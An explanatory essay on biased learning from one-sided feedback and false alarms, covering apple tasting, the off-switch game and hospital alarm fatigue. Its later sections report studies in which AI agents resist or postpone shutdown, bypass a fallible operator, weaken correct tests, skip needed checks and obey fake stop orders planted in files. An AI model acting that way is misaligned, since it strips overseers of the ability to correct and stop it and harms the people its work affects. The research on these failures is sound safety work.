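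Denrell (2024) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even if a poor first impression leads an agent to check less rather than stop checking altogether. In Denrell's example, the true average payoff is zero. A learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive, but only one more if it is negative. Suppose the first two average +1. The ten new samples will average about zero, so the overall average shrinks to about 2/12, or 0.17. If the first two average −1, the single new sample dilutes them much less, and the overall average is about −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but bad starts have a larger effect on the final average. When the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the mean final average across learners is −0.14, and about 59% of learners end up below zero.

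Learners that use a fixed step size have the same bias. Bayesian learners, which account for how much evidence they have, hold beliefs that are right on average across all learners. Even so, in the case Denrell analyzed, where payoffs and prior both follow bell curves, more than half of Bayesian learners underestimate the option. The bias fades as samples accumulate, but for sensor B that would take many thousands of checks.

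Language models also commit early when they get feedback only on the option they choose. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model delegate arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. The model saw each helper's record so far, but learned nothing new about a helper it didn't pick. In 30 runs of 50 rounds each, GPT-4, GPT-5 and a smaller Qwen model usually settled on one helper within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and kept to it. Fifty rounds are too few to tell 60% from 50% reliably, so even a careful agent would sometimes have finished with the worse helper. But by settling so early, the models gave up most of the evidence they could have had.

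Choi and colleagues compared the models with the upper confidence bound algorithm, which scores each helper by the highest success rate that is still plausible given its record. A helper with few trials has a wide range of plausible rates, so the algorithm goes back to it. The algorithm chose the better helper more consistently than the language models did. In larger experiments, telling the models to balance trying new helpers against using the best one often worked worse than choosing helpers at random.

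Other experiments have found the same habit. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that Gemma 2 models given ten options, and not reasoning step by step first, tried only about a quarter of them and hardly any new ones after the tenth round. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models learned slowly, chose rigidly and rarely retried an option that had done badly. Making their output more random changed their surface behavior but not their underlying strategy.

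Training can make this worse while improving the average score, so a developer who looks only at that score would miss the problem. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), trained agents lost less in total than the untrained model, but in episodes of 300 rounds they were more likely to abandon the best option and never return to it.

### Apple tasting

Computer scientists study one-sided feedback as the apple tasting problem, which Helmbold and colleagues introduced in 1992. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) describes a worker in a packing plant who judges each apple by its appearance and can taste it to find out whether it is rotten. Tasting a good apple wastes it, but a rotten apple that the worker doesn't taste goes to market. Checking an alarm is like tasting an apple, and a real alarm is like a rotten apple.

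The usual solution is to taste some apples that look fine. Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020), in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, use one of Helmbold and colleagues' algorithms for this. It tastes an apple that it would otherwise have rejected with probability

√((m + 1) / t)

where m is the number of mistakes so far and t is the number of apples tasted. After 100 tastings without a mistake, the algorithm tastes one rejected apple in ten. After 10,000 it tastes one in a hundred, but if it has made three mistakes by then, it tastes one in fifty. Brantley and colleagues needed this for a program that decides when to consult an expensive human expert instead of a cheap, unreliable labeling rule. When the program predicts that the two would agree, it doesn't ask the expert, so it can't discover that it was wrong.

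Helmbold and colleagues also proved a guarantee. Take any learner that would make at most M₊ wasted checks and M₋ misses if it saw the truth about every case. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the result that a randomized version with one-sided feedback makes on average at most

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

mistakes in T cases. With 20 wasted checks and 4 misses, this comes to 420 mistakes in 10,000 alarms, compared with 24 under full feedback. In a million alarms it comes to 4,020. The number of mistakes keeps growing, but the share of alarms that the learner gets wrong falls from about 4% to 0.4%.

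The square root comes from balancing wasted checks against missed real alarms. Suppose alarms come in countless types, one always real and the rest always false. A learner with full feedback needs to miss the real type only once, but with one-sided feedback it could miss that type every time without noticing. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) describes a strategy without randomness that checks a type only after ignoring it √T times. In 10,000 alarms, the learner ignores each type 100 times and then checks it once. No more than 100 types can turn up that often, so it makes at most about 100 wasted checks, and it misses the real type at most 100 times. Raman and colleagues proved that no strategy can do fundamentally better in this case. If instead one type were always false and the rest real, the learner could check everything until it found the false one, and would make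 only one mistake.

Learning without randomness is useful against an opponent who might predict or manipulate the random checks, but it leads to more mistakes when even the best rule is sometimes wrong. If that rule errs 100 times in 10,000 cases, the bounds that Chase and Mehalel proved are roughly 200 mistakes for a randomized learner and 1,000 for a deterministic one, ignoring constants and logarithms. Choosing the order of the cases, as a team can when it works through a backlog, can also reduce mistakes. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, showed that for some problems the number of mistakes then grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases. With noisy labels, though, the extra mistakes still grow at least roughly as fast as the square root of the number of cases.

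These guarantees offer less protection for sensor B than they seem to, because they count every mistake equally. In 10,000 alarms about ten are real, so an agent that never checked an alarm would make only about ten mistakes, far fewer than the guarantees allow. By this standard, ignoring the sensor is nearly the best possible policy, even though it loses 100,000 units.

Grant and Leslie assign a separate loss to each kind of error. They analyze Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a value at random from those plausible given its evidence and acts as if that value were true. They prove that the extra loss, compared with an agent that knows the true odds, grows only about as fast as √(d × T), where d is the number of features that describe a case and T is the number of cases. Even with this bound, a single missed alarm can cause a very large loss.

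An agent that uses Thompson sampling reduces its checking gradually. The agent whose prior was worth 1,000 alarms stopped checking after 2,334 false ones. With the same prior and evidence, a Thompson sampler would still check 37% of B's alarms. After 10,000 false alarms it would check about 4%, and at that rate it would take more than three years, on average, to find a real one.

### The attentional learning trap

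An agent usually has more information about an alarm than which sensor it came from. This might include the weather, the time of day and what the machinery was doing. With one-sided feedback, the agent can learn to ignore the detail that matters for judging the alarm.

Suppose the pump-room detector gives false alarms when the air is humid and the pump is off, but its alarms are worth checking in all other conditions. An operator finds several false alarms on humid nights, concludes that humidity causes them, and starts ignoring every alarm on a humid night, even when the pump is running. Checking an alarm that sounded while the pump was running would show that the pump matters, but the operator no longer checks alarms on humid nights.

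Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, tested this with 101 people who played beekeepers. The cartoon bees varied in four features, and a particular combination of two features identified the quarter of bees that were dangerous. Harvesting honey from a friendly hive earned 2 cents, harvesting from a dangerous one cost 10, and avoiding a hive earned nothing. One group learned what kind of bee lived in every hive, while the other learned this only when they tried to harvest. Both groups had 64 chances to learn and then took a test without feedback.

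People with full feedback chose correctly in 81.5% of the test cases, compared with 71.5% for those with one-sided feedback. The second group's mistakes were partly systematic. Their choices fitted a rule based on a single feature 83% of the time, compared with 74% in the first group, so they consistently avoided some hives that would have earned them points. When asked which features mattered, 23% of that group named the right pair, compared with 40% of those with full feedback, although this difference was only borderline significant. The groups didn't differ significantly in the points they earned on the test, partly because a few people with full feedback harvested from nearly every hive and got stung.

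Rich and Gureckis also ran simulations to find out what causes the trap. The bias appeared only when a simulated learner had one-sided feedback and shifted its attention toward features that seemed useful. It disappeared when the learner got the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen cases, so the bias came from which cases the learner saw, not how few it saw. With full feedback, narrowing attention helped.

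Language-model agents can lose a relevant detail when they write notes for themselves. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents a series of maintenance tasks in which the code was correct but a test of it was out of date. Each failing test was a false alarm, and the right repair was to update it. After ten such tasks, the agents had often written down a procedure such as updating the test whenever it disagrees with the code. The researchers then gave them 50 cases in which the test was right and a safeguard was broken. Agents weakened tests that had correctly caught the fault when their notes were loaded. In one case, the faulty code gave administrator rights to an unknown role.

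The effect varied between models. Liang and colleagues also used ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, because the tests contradict the instructions. Notes from the maintenance tasks raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but hardly changed Claude Fable 5's.

In another experiment, users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agents then got simulated tasks with much higher stakes, where asking the user or running an optional check would have revealed a problem. Without notes from the earlier chores, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%. These agents were following an instruction, not reacting to repeated false alarms, but they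 made a similar error. They treated a request that made sense for one chore as a general rule, and 93% of the notes were broader than what the user had said. Better notes would solve only part of the problem, because agents given the raw transcript instead still failed 10% to 60% of the time.

### Hidden misses and visible accidents

An agent that ignores sensor B misses a real alarm about once every 50 days. It can learn from the miss only if the miss is discovered.

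Many misses stay hidden. An intruder may copy files without anybody noticing, and a customer may never dispute a fraudulent payment. The agent or somebody else suffers the loss, but the agent's records look the same as if the alarm had been false, and may even seem to confirm that it was right to ignore the sensor. Rich and Gureckis mention evidence that people who get no feedback sometimes remember the outcome they expected as if it had happened. Software does the equivalent if it logs unchecked alarms as false. Such an agent becomes more and more certain that the alarms are false without checking them, and more experience will not correct it.

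If every miss causes an obvious accident, the agent effectively has full feedback, because it can tell whether an ignored alarm was real by whether an accident follows. The hot stove effect then disappears, but the agent can still forget too quickly. With a step size of 0.1, after an accident it would check the next 56 alarms, which takes less than three days, and then usually go back to ignoring the sensor until the next accident. Over the long run it would ignore about 95% of B's alarms, compared with about 70% for a step size of 0.01 and about 17% for 0.001.

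This correction also depends on someone connecting the accident to the alarm. An operator who muted the detector months ago may believe that the leak came without warning, and investigators who blame a corroded pipe may never check the alarm log. The agent then suffers the accident without learning anything about the sensor.

So an agent can safely learn the weight from experience when real alarms are common compared with the length of its memory, as they are for sensor A. For a sensor like B, it must also find out about every miss and be able to survive each one. The first miss it can learn from comes, on average, 50 days after it stops checking and causes a loss of 10,000 units.

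## Stop commands from a fallible human

A person's order to stop is also a safety alarm. It is a hit if the agent was about to do harm and a false alarm if the action was harmless. Supervisors sometimes stop harmless actions and miss harmful ones, so an agent that reasons about its supervisor's reliability may come to discount the order, much as an operator discounts a noisy gas detector. The agent then loses a warning, and its supervisor has one less way to correct it.

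### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modeled this as a game between a robot and a human. The robot wants what is best for the human but is unsure how good its planned action would be. It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting while the human either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot compares deferring with the better of the other two options:

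incentive to defer = average of (chance that the person allows the action × value of the action) − the larger of (average value of the action, 0)

Suppose a software agent at the chemical plant plans to restart a pump. There is an 80% chance that this gains 10 units and a 20% chance that a stuck valve makes it cost 20, so acting at once is worth 4 units on average. The operator can see the valve but makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the restart would be good or bad. Deferring is then worth

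0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

An agent that defers to its operator gains 8 units on average if the operator never errs, 6.8 if the operator errs 10% of the time, and 4 if the operator errs one-third of the time. Acting at once also gains 4 on average, so at higher error rates the agent does better on average by bypassing the operator.

The precision of the stop order, meaning the share of stop orders that are justified, gives the same answer. Obeying saves 20 units if the restart would have been harmful and gives up 10 if it would have been fine, so by the cost-loss rule the agent should obey if the precision is above a third. The precision is 69% when the operator errs 10% of the time and exactly a third when the operator errs a third of the time.

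Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an agent, however confident in its plan, never has a reason to bypass a person who always decides correctly. Such a person stops only harmful actions, so waiting for that person's decision can't make things worse.

Real people make the two kinds of mistake at different rates. In 2017, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, showed that five numbers settle the agent's choice: the chance that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each case. For the pump, the incentive to defer is

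4 × hit rate − 8 × false-alarm rate

so the agent defers only if the operator is more than twice as likely to stop a harmful restart as a good one. An inattentive operator who stops 30% of harmful restarts and 5% of good ones passes this test. A nervous operator who stops every harmful restart but also 60% of good ones fails it, and the agent would bypass the person who never misses a danger.

An agent has more reason to defer to a person whose mistakes are mostly about small matters. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model of a fallible human, errors become rarer as the stakes rise. At one setting of that model, the operator would mistakenly stop 27% of good restarts but allow only 12% of harmful ones, because the harm is twice as large as the gain. The agent would still gain about 1.4 units by deferring.

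### How confidence and a bad record remove the reason to defer

As an agent becomes surer of its own judgment, it tolerates fewer mistakes from its supervisor. The table varies the chance that the restart is good and keeps the gain and loss for the pump the same.

| Chance that the restart is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring if the operator errs 10% of the time | Highest error rate at which the agent defers |
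|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.00 | 6.80 | 33% |
| 90% | 7.00 | 7.90 | 18% |
| 95% | 8.50 | 8.45 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.70 | 8.89 | 2% |

An agent that is certain what it should do will bypass an operator whose error rate is anything above zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler's judgment is poor, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. The same reasoning is dangerous when the agent is certain but wrong about what it should do.

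For an agent whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², they split the incentive into two parts:

incentive to defer = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance that the person overrules the agent

Responsiveness is how much the person's chance of allowing the action rises with each extra unit of value. The second part is the value that would be lost by deferring if the off switch went off at random. When the agent has little uncertainty, σ² is small and the first part is close to zero. If the person presses the switch at random, responsiveness is zero, and so is the first part.

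A record of mistaken stops can also end deference, by raising the agent's estimate of e. Suppose an agent starts with an estimate of 10%, based on two errors in 20 decisions. Three mistaken stops in a row raise the estimate to 22%, which is enough to end deference if the agent is 90% sure of its actions. An agent that is only 80% sure would keep deferring until the eighth mistaken stop.

Often nobody knows whether a stop was mistaken. Checking a gas alarm reveals whether there was a leak, but obeying a stop order prevents the action that would have shown whether the order was right. The agent may then rely on its own opinion. If it is 99% sure of the restart and thinks the operator errs 10% of the time, it will conclude that a stop order is 92% likely to be wrong. If it then records the order as an error, like software that logs unchecked alarms as false, its estimate of e rises without any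 new evidence.

An agent can also learn from a stop order that more is at stake than it thought. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a human request to stop is a credible sign that carrying on could be catastrophic, so many agents that care about the outcome would want to shut down. Higher stakes do justify more deference, up to a point. If a bad restart did 200 units of harm instead of 20, an agent that was 99% sure a restart was safe would defer to an operator with an error rate of up to 17%, instead of 2%. But if a supervisor often stops the agent over trifles, the agent has less reason to infer a catastrophe from the next order.

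### Keeping the agent uncertain

One reply is to build agents that estimate their own uncertainty. *The Off-Switch Game* models the human's decision but not how the agent came to its beliefs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds that step. The person first sends the agent a set of choices, such as which of two risotto recipes they prefer, and the agent uses these to estimate what the person values. The person has bounded rationality, which here means that they may confuse options that are close in value but rarely confuse ones that are far apart.

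Deferring is always best when the agent is uncertain and the person never errs. If the person sometimes errs, whether an uncertain agent should defer depends on the numbers, as it does for the pump. For an agent with no uncertainty, deferring to a person who errs is never the best option. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, an agent that kept only its single best estimate of the person's values never deferred.

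Asking can also carry a penalty. If the pump agent loses one unit for interrupting the operator, it defers only while e is below a quarter, and an agent that is certain won't defer even to a perfect operator. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep the off switch shouldn't penalize the agent for contacting them.

A designer could make the agent less certain than its evidence warrants, but the agent would then earn less. If restarts are good 99% of the time and the operator errs 10% of the time, an agent programmed to believe that only 80% of restarts are good will defer to the operator and earn 8.89 units per restart instead of 9.70. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that such losses grow when the agent has more actions to choose from.

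The agent's uncertainty must also cover the right possibilities. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, an agent pursues a person's goals while learning what they are. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed cases in which a programmer's error in the agent's model of human values removes its incentive to follow shutdown commands. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) reports that an agent whose model leaves out something the person cares about obeys less than it should, while one whose model includes irrelevant features obeys more. It therefore recommends erring toward a more complex model. It also suggests that a certain kind of learner should nearly always obey a person's first order, so if it is inclined to refuse, its model is probably missing something.

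None of this guarantees that an agent will obey someone who raises false alarms. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent will shut down when it should if four conditions hold. One of them is that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown, which means a false-alarm rate of zero.

### Making the human signal better

Some apparent human errors come from the way developers ask for people's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a person who cares about two conflicting things. Developers who train language models on human preferences usually make people pick one of two answers, even when neither is better overall. A person might then favor one consideration today and the other tomorrow. Each choice is reasonable, but the reversals look like noise, and an agent without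 uncertainty will treat the person as unreliable and stop deferring.

Their remedy is to let people say that they can't compare the options, and to give the agent incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked. Deferring to a rational person is then never worse than the alternatives, even for an agent without uncertainty. This removes errors caused by forcing people to choose, but it doesn't help when an operator misreads the valve. An agent without uncertainty still has no reason to defer to a person who is really mistaken.

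A stop order may also come from someone other than its supposed sender. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded software tasks and tested how seven language models responded. When the models could check a request's digital signature, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Without signatures, failures on a set of command-line tasks rose from 12% to 48% for Qwen 3.8 27B and from 0% to 23% for Claude Fable 5.

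Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop orders in files and query results that the models read during those tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had failed to comply with only 4% of the genuine unsigned requests, also stopped for 26 of the 32 fake ones. Qwen stopped for none and Fable 5 for one. Most models that obeyed genuine orders more readily also stopped for more fakes, as if they had the same sensor with a lower alarm threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro did fairly well on both, failing to comply with 7% of genuine requests and stopping for five fakes. The fakes all used one wording, though, so the rates for genuine and fake orders aren't strictly comparable.

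A signature shows who sent an order, but the sender may still be wrong. The models also carried on for reasons other than doubt about the sender. In recorded sessions with real developers, 61% of the failures to comply came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed it was valid. In one test, Kimi K3 verified that a shutdown request was genuine, then postponed the shutdown because its finished work was "unsubmitted".

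### Giving the order priority over every task

In the later paper, Benavoli and colleagues propose ruling out that comparison. A designer might first try giving the agent a bonus for obeying a stop order. If the bonus is 100 units and each task is worth 10, the agent will obey when one task is at stake but not when eleven are. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. An infinite bonus would outweigh any number of tasks, but then the agent couldn't choose between tasks, since infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 8.

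The paper's solution is a lexicographic ranking. The agent first compares its options by whether they comply with the person's instruction about shutting down, and compares their task value only if they tie. No amount of task value can make up for disobeying, which is what "non-Archimedean" means in the title. The ranking also prevents the agent from shutting itself down when the person wants it to keep running.

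This is the only reply so far that keeps the agent obedient when most stop orders are mistaken, because the order's force doesn't depend on how often such orders are right. But the agent loses the value of the work that false alarms interrupt. With an operator who errs 40% of the time, the pump agent would earn 3.2 units per restart by obeying, compared with 4 by acting at once. That loss may be worth accepting if the agent's own estimates are unreliable, but it grows with the number of needless stops.

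The proof doesn't cover mistaken orders. Benavoli and colleagues assume that human error affects only the person's judgments about tasks, because a wish to shut an agent down is simple enough for a fallible person to express correctly. If an operator presses stop after misreading the valve, the agent will obey, but stopping won't achieve what the operator wants. Stopping must also be safe, as it is when a qualified pilot can take over from an autopilot. Giving stop commands absolute priority also creates the same difficulty as treating ruin as an infinite loss. If there is any chance that the agent has missed an order, it could keep checking for one and never get to its task.

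Benavoli and colleagues do not settle how to build such a ranking into a real system. They warn that an agent may not learn it from examples of human preferences. If those examples don't record whether the person had asked for a shutdown, the agent may learn only that people usually prefer it to stay on.

Telling a model to put shutdown commands first reduces resistance but doesn't always eliminate it. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When that instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. In a follow-up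 by other researchers, three leading models stopped resisting once they were told how to comply or why the shutdown was happening.

Incomplete preferences offer another way to make obedience independent of the operator's error rate. Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between courses of action of the same length. Such an agent has no reason to resist a stop order just to run longer, even if the order is probably mistaken. Thorstad objects that longer runs are often better because the agent can do more good in them. In small grid games, agents trained to have such preferences choose short and long runs about equally often, even when the long run would earn far more.

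## How people respond to unreliable alarms

Most of the evidence on how people treat unreliable alarms comes from hospitals, where monitors log every alarm and researchers can film nurses to measure how long they take to respond. When earlier false alarms weaken the response to later ones, hospital staff call it alarm fatigue, and psychologists who study it in the laboratory usually call it the cry-wolf effect. Neither term explains why the response weakens. A nurse who is slow to respond might be worn out, no longer notice the sound, or have correctly judged that the patient is fine.

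### How often a hospital alarm needs a response

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the 77 beds of five intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors produced 2.56 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

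Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. About 97% of the alarms for one kind of slow rhythm were false, compared with 67% for a stopped heart and 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the monitor's leads, accounted for 45% of the 12,671 alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were too.

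A true alarm doesn't always call for action either. Monitors sounded 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal, and 502 were true. Of those, 334 came from one patient, whose implanted device ended each episode. Under the treatment guidelines that Drew and colleagues used, an episode needs drug treatment only if it lasts at least 30 seconds, and only 12 did. So about 1 in 300 of the alarms signaled an episode long enough to treat with drugs. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died.

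Some of the noise came from settings left at their defaults. One patient with a known, persistent rhythm disorder set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days, partly because their heart rate hovered just above the default limit of 130 beats a minute. The nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and turned the rhythm alarm into a silent message.

Even fewer alarms matter on ordinary children's wards, where each patient can generate 152 alarms a day and as few as 1% are clinically important, according to *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019). A nurse with four such patients would get about 25 alarms an hour. If each took two minutes to answer, the nurse would spend 50 minutes of every hour on alarms, so the nurse has to leave some waiting.

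### How long nurses take to answer

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but didn't measure how nurses responded to them. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients for 210 hours, with half of the patients in intensive care and half on an ordinary ward. They called an alarm valid if it correctly reported the patient's condition, and actionable if it led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. On the ward, 39% of alarms were valid and 1% were actionable. In intensive care, 76% were valid and 13% were actionable.

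Researchers timed how long the nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, after each potentially critical alarm that sounded with no clinician present. They then compared this response time with the number of alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours that had needed no action.

| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
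|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, the typical response became much slower as these alarms accumulated. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, but the slowest responses went from under half an hour to more than an hour. An average would hide this pattern, and the slowest responses are the most likely to endanger a child.

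The study can't show that the earlier alarms caused the delays. It included too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was. A child who sets off 80 alarms in two hours may also make the nurse busier, or the nurse may have just looked in and seen the child kicking at a loose sensor. Bonafide and colleagues called the result consistent with alarm fatigue and asked for larger studies.

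Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* describes a study, published in 2017, in which researchers filmed 38 nurses and 100 patients for 551 hours and analyzed several influences on response time together. The average response took seven minutes. Nurses responded faster if they had only one patient, had less than a year of experience, or had already responded to an alarm from the same patient. They also responded faster when no family member was at the bedside, and fastest for lethal heart rhythms. They became a little slower with each hour of a shift. But when the researchers looked only at actionable alarms, the average response took less than a minute.

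That last result suggests that nurses could often tell which alarms mattered before they reached the room, but it may somewhat overstate their ability. An alarm that nobody answers until the problem has passed is less likely to lead to treatment, so reviewers might count it as needing no action. The 2015 definition tried to prevent this by including alarms that staff should have acted on. Actionable alarms are also rare. The 2015 ward recordings contained only about 14 among 1,431 alarms, and nurses who missed one in ten actionable alarms would still answer 14 in a row 23% of the time.

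### How nurses choose which alarms to answer

*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) used cameras to record how nurses responded to 5,451 critical alarms in a Dutch neonatal unit with private rooms. The cameras photographed the doors of ten infants' rooms every five seconds for a total of 99 days. Each alarm also went to the nurses' handheld devices. When no nurse was in the room, one came within 90 seconds for 26% of the alarms.

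Nurses' responses depended strongly on the type of alarm. The odds that a nurse would come were 1.47 times as high for a slow heartbeat as for low blood oxygen, but only 0.35 times as high for a ventilator problem as for low blood oxygen. If nurses answered 26% of the oxygen alarms, they would answer about 34% of the heartbeat alarms and 11% of the ventilator alarms. Differences between infants explained another 30% of the variation. Nurses came less often to infants with chronic lung disease, whose oxygen alarms mostly need no action, and more often to unstable infants, such as those with sepsis.

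The odds that a nurse responded also rose by 15% for every extra 20 seconds an alarm lasted. Half of the oxygen alarms stopped within ten seconds, probably before anybody could walk to the room. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that short alarms were also common in a Kenyan newborn unit, where 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. Waiting to see whether an alarm stops is a second check that takes almost no effort, but it delays the response. Nurses who responded within 90 seconds already took a median of 55 seconds, and Joshi and colleagues cite research that links low-oxygen episodes of more than a minute to death and disability in very premature infants.

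Joshi and colleagues also surveyed 56 nurses from the unit. Most considered critical alarms clinically relevant, yet only 23% reported going straight to the room. The others first looked at the handheld device, checked the infant's heart or breathing trace on a screen, and considered what they knew about the infant. They didn't think they received more alarms than they could handle. So these nurses left most critical alarms unanswered for at least 90 seconds but still valued them as information.

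A heavier alarm load doesn't have to slow responses to the most severe alarms. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analyzed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. Confirmation took one second longer for every 128 additional alarms an hour if the alarm was high-severity, and for every 4.8 if it was low-severity.

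The rural hospital had about 30 alarms an hour and the two busier ones about 120. By these estimates, a difference that large would add less than a second to the high-severity responses and about 19 seconds to the low-severity ones. The high-severity estimate is imprecise, but even the least favorable end of its range implies a delay of only 1.3 seconds. (Confirming an alarm is not the same as helping the patient, of course, and the recordings covered only the confirmation.)

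### What nurses report about themselves

Questionnaire results are bleaker than those from the recordings. Ali and Alharbi (2024), in *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, surveyed 216 nurses at two hospitals in Makkah, Saudi Arabia. About 66% said they switch off or mute persistent alarms, and 56% said false alarms had reduced their trust. Nurses who said that fewer than 30% of their alarms needed no action averaged 27.6 on a fatigue scale with a maximum of 52, while those who said that more than 70% needed no action averaged 35.4.

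The same nurses supplied both numbers, and one who is fed up with alarms may also give a higher estimate of how many are useless. The fatigue score was not significantly related to experience or to the number of patients per nurse, whereas both were related to response time in the Philadelphia recordings. The scale may therefore measure how nurses feel about alarms better than it predicts how they respond to them. Nurses' accounts can also differ from recordings. Many of the Dutch nurses said they answer faster when parents are in the room, while the nurses recorded in Philadelphia answered more slowly when family was there, though the hospitals and patients were different.

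*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies published since 2015, which mostly asked nurses about their experiences. In one study, 93% of the nurses reported silencing or ignoring alarms because of alarm fatigue. Other studies linked alarms to headaches, anxiety and exhaustion. The reviewers included studies regardless of quality, so the 93% figure is a poor guide to how often nurses neglect an alarm that matters.

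The review also describes a case in which staff turned off a patient's alarms after surgery and never turned them back on. Nobody noticed that the patient was struggling to breathe, and the patient died. Muting a monitor is riskier than ignoring one alarm, because it also silences later alarms that a nurse might have answered.

Lu, Kuo and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 nurses in Taipei for *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management*. The nurses described a fairly elaborate way of deciding which alarms to discount. Some widened the alarm limits for stable patients but not for those in critical danger. One might ignore an alarm that rang too often and reset its limits, but would suspect a real problem if it kept ringing after the limits were reset. All of the staff rushed to a red alarm, no matter whose patient it was. Interviews can't establish how well this approach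 works.

### Matching the response rate to the alarm

In a hospital, the patients with the most false alarms may differ from other patients in many ways. A laboratory experiment can change the precision of the alarms while keeping the rest of the task the same.

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, had people track a target and interrupted them with warnings. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and fast responses to warnings. People responded quickly when precision (the share of warnings that were real) was high and slowly when it was low. In between, their response times fell into a fast cluster and a slow one. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, report that quick responses predominated in this experiment when at least 39% of warnings were real,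 and slow ones when only 25% were. The participants showed a clear cry-wolf effect, and Getty and colleagues judged their strategies essentially optimal for the experiment's payoffs.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, had 138 students work on a demanding task while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the students took the less sensible approach of matching their response rate to the share of alarms that were real, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were real and three-quarters when three-quarters were. Only about 10% answered all of the alarms or none.

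Suppose that a quarter of the alarms are real and that both kinds of error are equally bad. Someone who never responds makes the right choice 75% of the time. Someone who responds to a random quarter is right on a quarter of the real alarms and three-quarters of the false ones:

0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5%

If three-quarters of the alarms are real, matching again gives 62.5%, while always responding gives 75%.

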